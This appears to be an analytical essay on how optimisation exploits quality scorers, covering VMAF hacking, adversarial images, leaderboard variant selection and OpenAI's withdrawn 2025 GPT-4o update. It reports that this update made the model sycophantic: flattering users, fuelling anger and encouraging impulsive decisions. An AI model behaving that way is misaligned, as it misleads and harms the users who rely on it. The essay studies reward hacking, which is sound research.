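Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, sharpened four videos or stretched their contrast before compressing them. They used a genetic algorithm to find settings that raised VMAF while barely lowering SSIM, an older measure of similarity to the original. On one video, VMAF rose from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. On another, sharpening did not raise VMAF. The researchers thought frames from before and after looked almost the same, but they did not test this with viewers.

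Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a memo from Netflix, traces the effect to two of the measures inside VMAF. One is visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's information reaches the viewer:

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²v/(σ_V² + σ_N²)) / Σ log₂(1 + v/σ_N²).

The sums run over small regions of the frame. In each region, v is the variance of the original, g is the contrast of the altered frame relative to the original, σ_V² is the variance of any added distortion, and σ_N² is a constant for noise in human vision. Compression usually makes g less than 1. Multiplying the contrast alone by 1.5 gives g = 1.5 and σ_V = 0. If v is 15 times σ_N², VIF rises from 1 to 1.28, as if the altered frame carried more of the original's information than the original does.

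The other measure, the detail loss metric (DLM), normally counts a frame's fine detail only up to the amount in the original. But if horizontal and vertical detail have grown in the same proportion, as they do when contrast increases, it counts all the extra detail.

Li's remedy is VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which caps g at 1 and removes the extra credit in DLM. The table gives Li's scores for the first frame of a test video, without the usual maximum of 100. The last row uses a mode of the open-source video encoder libaom that sharpens frames before compression in order to raise VMAF.

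| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast stretched (histogram equalisation) | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

Li also found that the scores from both versions agreed with human ratings about equally well on two datasets. The videos in those datasets had been compressed and rescaled but not sharpened, so this comparison could not have revealed the flaw.

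NEG suits comparisons of how faithfully different encoders preserve the original video. It is not always a better measure of how a video looks, because Li notes that moderate enhancement can please viewers, and NEG does not count that benefit.

### 618 videos, six of them shown to viewers

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger attack, on 618 videos from professional cameras, ordinary users and computer graphics. They tried several common adjustments to brightness, contrast and sharpness, and tuned the settings for each video with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm needed only VMAF's scores, so the same attack would work on a scorer behind an API. To save time, they tuned on the first ten frames.

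The most effective adjustment was CLAHE, which stretches contrast separately in each small area of the frame. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%. Plain histogram equalisation, which had no settings to tune, still raised the score by more than 37.9% for a quarter of the videos.

The baseline for these percentages was the score of an identical copy, which is about 100, so a gain of 218.8% means a score above 300. The researchers must have switched off the usual maximum, which would have hidden nearly all of this gain. Compressed videos score lower, so they have more room to gain. One that scores 70 can rise 30 points before it reaches 100. When Siniukov and colleagues compressed some of their altered videos, the gains stayed about the same and were generally larger at high bitrates.

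The test with viewers was much smaller, covering six videos, each in the original and five altered versions. Viewers, 114 in all, gave 1,584 answers about which of two versions looked better. VMAF had risen by 46% on average, but viewers preferred the original in 58.3% of the comparisons that included it. If they had seen no difference, the figure should have been close to 50%. If every pair appeared equally often, about 528 answers involved the original, enough to show a clear preference for it. Siniukov and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the original and altered versions were mostly indistinguishable.

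The average also hides differences in viewer ratings between adjustments that raised VMAF by similar amounts. Viewers gave their lowest ratings to gamma correction (a change in brightness) combined with sharpening, which had raised VMAF by about 35 points on these videos. They gave their highest ratings to a tone-mapping method, which rebalances light and dark areas and had raised VMAF by about 36 points. The paper also states that quality usually fell when VMAF rose by more than 50 points, but gives only example frames as evidence.

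### Gains against the resistant version

Siniukov and colleagues then attacked NEG on 22 compressed videos, using gamma correction and sharpening. The score rose by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%, with gains above 5% on 15 of the videos.

The cap stops a frame from scoring better than the original, but a compressed frame usually falls short of it. Sharpening before compression can restore some of the lost contrast, which still raises the NEG score. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* (Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin, 2022) reports a result consistent with this explanation: contrast changes and sharpening could not raise NEG until the attack included compression.

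Some of the gain in NEG score may reflect a real improvement, because restoring lost contrast can make a video look better. The viewers in the 2021 test judged videos tuned for ordinary VMAF, so we can't tell from their answers whether the gains in NEG score came with any loss of quality.

Encoder developers have a strong incentive to raise VMAF. Siniukov and colleagues cite work on libaom in which altering the frames before compression cut the bitrate by 37.91% at the same VMAF score, while better compression choices alone cut it by 4.69%. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* reports that another encoder now has a mode that sharpens frames for VMAF without running it, which developers can do once they know what the scorer rewards.

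Netflix announced a new generation of models, v1, in its *VMAF* repository in June 2026, and Fora Soft reports that versions for high-dynamic-range video followed in October. Fora Soft also says that v1 applies the NEG limits by default, drops VIF, and adds measures of colour and of banding, the visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient. Most tools still used the older models in 2026. The 2021 results apply to those older models and are little evidence about v1, because it combines different measures.

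### Attacks on image-quality metrics

For still images, the 2022 paper gives clearer evidence that quality fell. It covers four full-reference metrics: DISTS and LPIPS, which compare images using neural network features, and HaarPSI and VIF, which use fixed formulas. For each metric, Siniukov and colleagues trained a small network to alter any image before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score higher. They trained it using the metric's gradient and a differentiable imitation of JPEG. The networks still raised average scores with ordinary JPEG compression, by between 2% for HaarPSI and 20% for VIF.

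They then asked 531 people to choose between two compressed images, one of which the network had altered before compression. The table shows how often the metric and the participants preferred the altered image.

| Metric under attack | Metric preferred altered image | People preferred altered image |
|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

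People preferred the unaltered image in all four cases, so the alterations made the images visibly worse. The metrics' percentages all match whole numbers out of 80, which suggests about 80 pairs per metric. HaarPSI is a weak example of a successful attack, because its average score on these images fell by 1%.

Other metrics often exposed the attacks. SSIM and PSNR (which measures pixel differences from the original) worked best, because their scores dropped when an attack raised another metric's score. DISTS did not expose the attack on LPIPS, possibly because the two have a similar structure. Scorers built on CLIP may likewise share flaws.

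No-reference scorers rate an image without comparing it to an original. Benchmarks of black-box attacks on them typically limit the number of queries and how much the image may change, then measure how far the score moves. An invisible change leaves quality the same, so any rise in score is an error, and viewers need only confirm that they can't see a difference.

Image alterations too subtle for people to notice may still affect their judgements. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, participants gave the answer favoured by a subtle alteration in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network. The effect on people was very small, since choosing at random between the two possible answers would give 50%.

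### Evolved images with 99% confidence

The attacks above start from a real picture. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) instead started from random images and changed them with an evolutionary algorithm. The score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed a particular object, and the target judgement was whether a person would recognise that object.

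The main classifier was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step it altered one of these images at random, and the new image replaced the stored one in any class where it scored higher.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, the algorithm changed the colours of individual pixels, which produced something like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. In the indirect encoding, the algorithm evolved a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. Such networks tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many images exceeded 99.99%.

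The paper calls these images unrecognisable, although some of them do resemble their class. The indirect encoding could produce recognisable pictures, since people on the website PicBreeder had used it to breed them by choosing the ones they liked. But a few typical features were enough for the classifier, so there was no pressure on the algorithm to produce a whole object. For example, the evolved "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but did not show a ball.

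Nguyen and colleagues tried two defences:

- They averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the algorithm still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.
- They retrained the classifier with the evolved images in a class of their own. For ImageNet, this cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

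The improvement on ImageNet came partly from recognising the style of the images. The retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the new class. A scorer retrained on examples of reward hacking could similarly learn to reject a harmless style.

### Whether people could guess the label

Nguyen and colleagues did not test their claim about human recognition. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most with 200 online participants, on images made to fool classifiers. In the first, participants saw 48 of the indirectly encoded images one at a time and guessed which of two labels the machine had given each image. The incorrect option was a label taken at random from another image. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and a majority chose it for 45 of the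 48 images.

Later experiments gave participants harder choices, such as between the machine's first and second choices of label, or among all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which stayed high. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to calculate how often participants agreed with the machine on average. The table covers the experiments that used Nguyen's images.

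| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Name the image, using 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of 8 static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 labels, a participant who agreed with the machine on just two of 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have met this threshold. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

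In their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed participants an image with a fluorescent orange curve that the classifier had labelled "volcano". When the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", the curve was much less help in choosing a label, because it could fit any of them. Across ten images with such well-matched options, participants agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, only just above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the options were random. For a new set of static-like images, which the researchers made with a gradient method, agreement was no better than chance.

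"Unrecognisable" was therefore too strong for many of Nguyen's images. People could often see the features that the classifier had used, but could not tell from them what the image showed. The results also show that human tests depend heavily on the question, because people can seem to agree with the classifier about an image when the alternative label is absurd but disagree about the same image when the alternatives are plausible. None of these experiments tested whether people found the images attractive. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of them in a selective art competition, which accepted and displayed them.

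### Whether ordinary search finds the same flaws

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists and that someone can find it. How often an ordinary search would run into the flaw is a separate question. Suppose that a fraction ε of a generator's images for a prompt exploit it. Best-of-n then includes at least one such image with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 96 candidates, this is about 9% if ε is one in a thousand and 0.01% if ε is one in a million. A deliberate attack can succeed in either case because it does not rely on the generator producing the image by chance.

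An attack's success depends heavily on which images its search can easily reach. Against the same classifier, Nguyen's pixel-by-pixel evolution failed for most classes, while the indirect encoding succeeded with a quarter as many generations. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe. An image generator works like another encoding, since it turns noise vectors into images. Its training favours realistic images, so it probably produces abstract patterns like Nguyen's very rarely, and a mild search over its noise is unlikely to find them.

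The flaw in VMAF is a more common kind. Ordinary images differ in contrast and sharpness, so if a scorer for generated images overvalued either, even best-of-2 selection would favour the candidate with more of it. Each selection might do little harm, but the bias would affect nearly every search. Attacks that use simple adjustments, such as untuned histogram equalisation, are therefore more relevant to ordinary users than attacks that need thousands of carefully chosen changes.

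A user can look for such a bias without attacking the scorer by generating a few hundred images for each of several prompts and checking whether the score rises with contrast. A correlation alone would not prove a flaw, because viewers may like the extra contrast, as they liked the tone-mapped videos. To find out, the user could change only the contrast of some images and ask people which versions they prefer.

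## Evidence from systems in public use

In an experiment, researchers choose the scorer, the prompts and the judges. Once a company releases a system, people enter prompts that nobody selected and may act on the results, so public use can reveal failures that no test covered. The causes of these failures are harder to identify, because companies often change several things at once and keep their scorers private. Two cases from 2025, both mainly about chatbots, are unusually well documented. In one, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT. In the other, companies tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best.

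### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company had concluded that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

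In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* described the training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine which answers the model learns to give.

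The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The first account describes such feedback as a normal part of training, so the update probably changed how OpenAI used that feedback. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

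0.2 − 0.6w.

The less flattering answer leads by 0.08 at w = 0.2 and trails by 0.1 at w = 0.5. Training starts to favour the flattering answer once w passes one third, even though each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

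The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal. According to OpenAI, such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update was trained on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so that feedback could not serve as a held-out scorer. Side-by-side preferences are immediate reactions, and a user may enjoy a flattering answer but a week later regret the decision it encouraged.

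Here, users' immediate approval was part of the proxy, whereas in most of the image experiments a learned scorer stood in for people, who then disagreed with it. The A/B test suggests that the update succeeded if the target is whether users like an answer when they read it. But it failed to serve users over time, which a single click cannot measure.

### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

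Because OpenAI has direct knowledge of its own decisions and test results, its accounts are good evidence that it added the feedback signal, that its tests looked favourable, that testers had reservations and that it withdrew the model.

OpenAI was less certain about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change might have contributed once they were combined. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen individual cases where sycophancy got worse with memory, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

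A controlled test would involve retraining the model without the feedback signal but with the other changes, then comparing how often the two versions flatter users. Neither account reports such a test, the weights, the size of the A/B test or a measured rate of sycophancy. They also don't give results at increasing optimisation pressure. The model may have gone wrong because OpenAI trained it for too long on a reasonable mixture of rewards, or because the mixture was wrong from the start.

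OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. The accounts appeared within days of the withdrawal, so they are evidence of OpenAI's intentions, not of how well the changes worked.

### Best-of-n with whole models

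Arena, whose researchers trained FLUX.2-dev in the experiments described earlier, was called LMArena in 2025. On its Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The company fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes and rescales the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 50 points means winning 57% of votes.

Developers could test unreleased models there under code names, so they could enter many variants, see their scores and release the best one. This is best-of-n with whole models in place of images. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tried to measure how common this was. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 pairings from the site and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They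 found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems, for example, answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers also could not see the private variants' scores, so the counts do not show how much Meta gained by choosing among the variants.

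To test the effect directly, Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, entered two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The published margins of error suggest that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, at about 1.1 standard errors. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one to the other.

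### How much of the gain is noise

After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. A developer who picks the model with the highest of several such scores is therefore subject to the optimiser's curse described earlier.

The table gives the average gain from choosing the highest-scoring variant after each has received 3,000 votes. The last two columns assume that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

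| Variants tested | Gain with identical variants | Gain with different variants | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

The whole gain is noise when the variants are identical, but when they differ, the selection formula given earlier makes 20²/(20² + 6.3²), or 91%, of it real. This real part would persist however many votes people cast, because it reflects a difference in what voters prefer. It is still an advantage over a developer who can test only one version, but it does not inflate the released model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* instead treats the entire gain as selection bias and concludes that this bias would persist regardless of the number of votes.

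The paper's simulation produced larger gains but reports them inconsistently. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, these gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. The size of the gain therefore depends almost entirely on how much a company's variants differ, which neither the researchers nor LMArena measured across companies.

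### The operator's reply and the later rules

LMArena made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and LMArena's own analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table for identical variants. LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do not share the lucky errors that helped a variant win, so adding 3,000 of them to the original 3,000 would halve the effect of those errors.

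On access, LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several variants, capacity permitting. It said larger companies entered more because they develop more models. It also correctly noted that the scores of the two identical Aya models had overlapping margins of error, but a developer can still use noise to improve its rank by choosing the higher of two such scores.

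In an earlier reply, LMArena had said that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison thought this missed the main point, because companies could still test dozens of models and hide the weaker results. He said this rewards gaming and conceals how reliably a company builds good models.

LMArena had promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a broader rule on 18 September 2025, under which any model that the site tests anonymously before public release keeps a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes. LMArena also began to show the range of ranks compatible with each model's margin of error, which makes it easier to see when a lead may be noise.

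Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which were in force in October 2026, developers may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and do not require developers to disclose it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had asked for a limit, for disclosure of the number, and for Arena to publish every variant's score. The new rules correct for lucky votes, but developers still benefit from being able to choose among variants.

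### Voters' taste for style

New votes cannot correct a ranking in which a model leads because voters like its style. If people consistently prefer long, cheerful answers, new voters will also favour that model and make its lead more certain.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one it released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. Under LMArena's current rules, if a company gets a score through early access and then releases a different model, LMArena removes the score until it can test the released model.

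Arena's main tool for separating style from content dates from 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ · z))).

Here β is each model's strength after allowing for style, z contains the style differences between the two answers, and γ measures how much voters care about each difference. For length, the calculation divides the difference by the combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

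Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The number of emojis had almost no effect once the analysis controlled for the other features. With these corrections, Grok-3 and Meta's customised Llama 4 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that style contributed to the customised Llama 4's high position.

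The corrections are based on observational data and can remove real quality along with style. A longer answer to a maths problem, for instance, may be better because it includes the working. Li and colleagues point out this problem and suggest randomised trials. An operator could, for example, show voters the same content in two styles. The effects of style also vary by task. LMArena found that style affected votes differently in search, and in August 2025 it stopped applying the style correction by default on its search leaderboard.

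A preference for style can also be reasonable. Clear headings can make an answer easier to use, and someone who asks for encouragement may benefit from a cheerful reply. The preference becomes a problem when it leads people to vote for an answer they would reject after checking it. A quick vote, like a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, does not show whether the style helped the voter or misled them.

### Training on the leaderboard's own prompts

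Developers whose models appear on the site also see what its users ask. The *Leaderboard Illusion* team found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They then trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on data that differed only in the share from Chatbot Arena:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
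|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena, and the win rate is against Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is a general test of knowledge. The large gain on ArenaHard and the lack of one on MMLU suggest that the models learned to suit LMArena's prompts without becoming more knowledgeable. But GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard answers, and LMArena objected that a fixed set of prompts with a model as judge does not represent its human votes. The experiment shows that such data can raise a closely related score, but not how much it would change a model's rank on the leaderboard.

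### Votes on released image and video generators

Arena runs similar leaderboards for images and videos, where the same two problems can arise. A developer can choose whichever of several generators scored highest by luck, or one whose saturated colours win quick votes. Votes can also influence training through scorers like the one from Arena that Ban and colleagues used, so a bias among voters could affect the generator as well as its ranking.

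A change in how Arena collects votes has changed what some of its scores mean. Its video leaderboards began on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on videos that others had requested. The generators' names appeared after two votes, and Arena counted only the votes cast before then. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person knows best what the video should show, but nobody else now judges the same pair of videos.

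In January 2026, Arena began removing duplicate votes on images and videos, and in February it began filtering out vague image prompts. Such changes can alter a generator's score even if the generator stays the same. In May 2026, Arena updated the score of OpenAI's gpt-image-2 two weeks after listing it, and said that the new score reflected its full user base. The entry announcing the update does not give the size or direction of the change, which could have come from chance variation in the early votes or from differences between early and later voters.

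These votes measure how people judge a finished generator. They cannot show whether a learned scorer misled the generator's developer, because checking this requires the training scores, which companies rarely publish. Netflix published an analysis of the flaw in its scorer, VMAF, but that case concerns compressed video. The most useful record for a generator would be the training score and blind human votes for each version, including those the company decided not to release.
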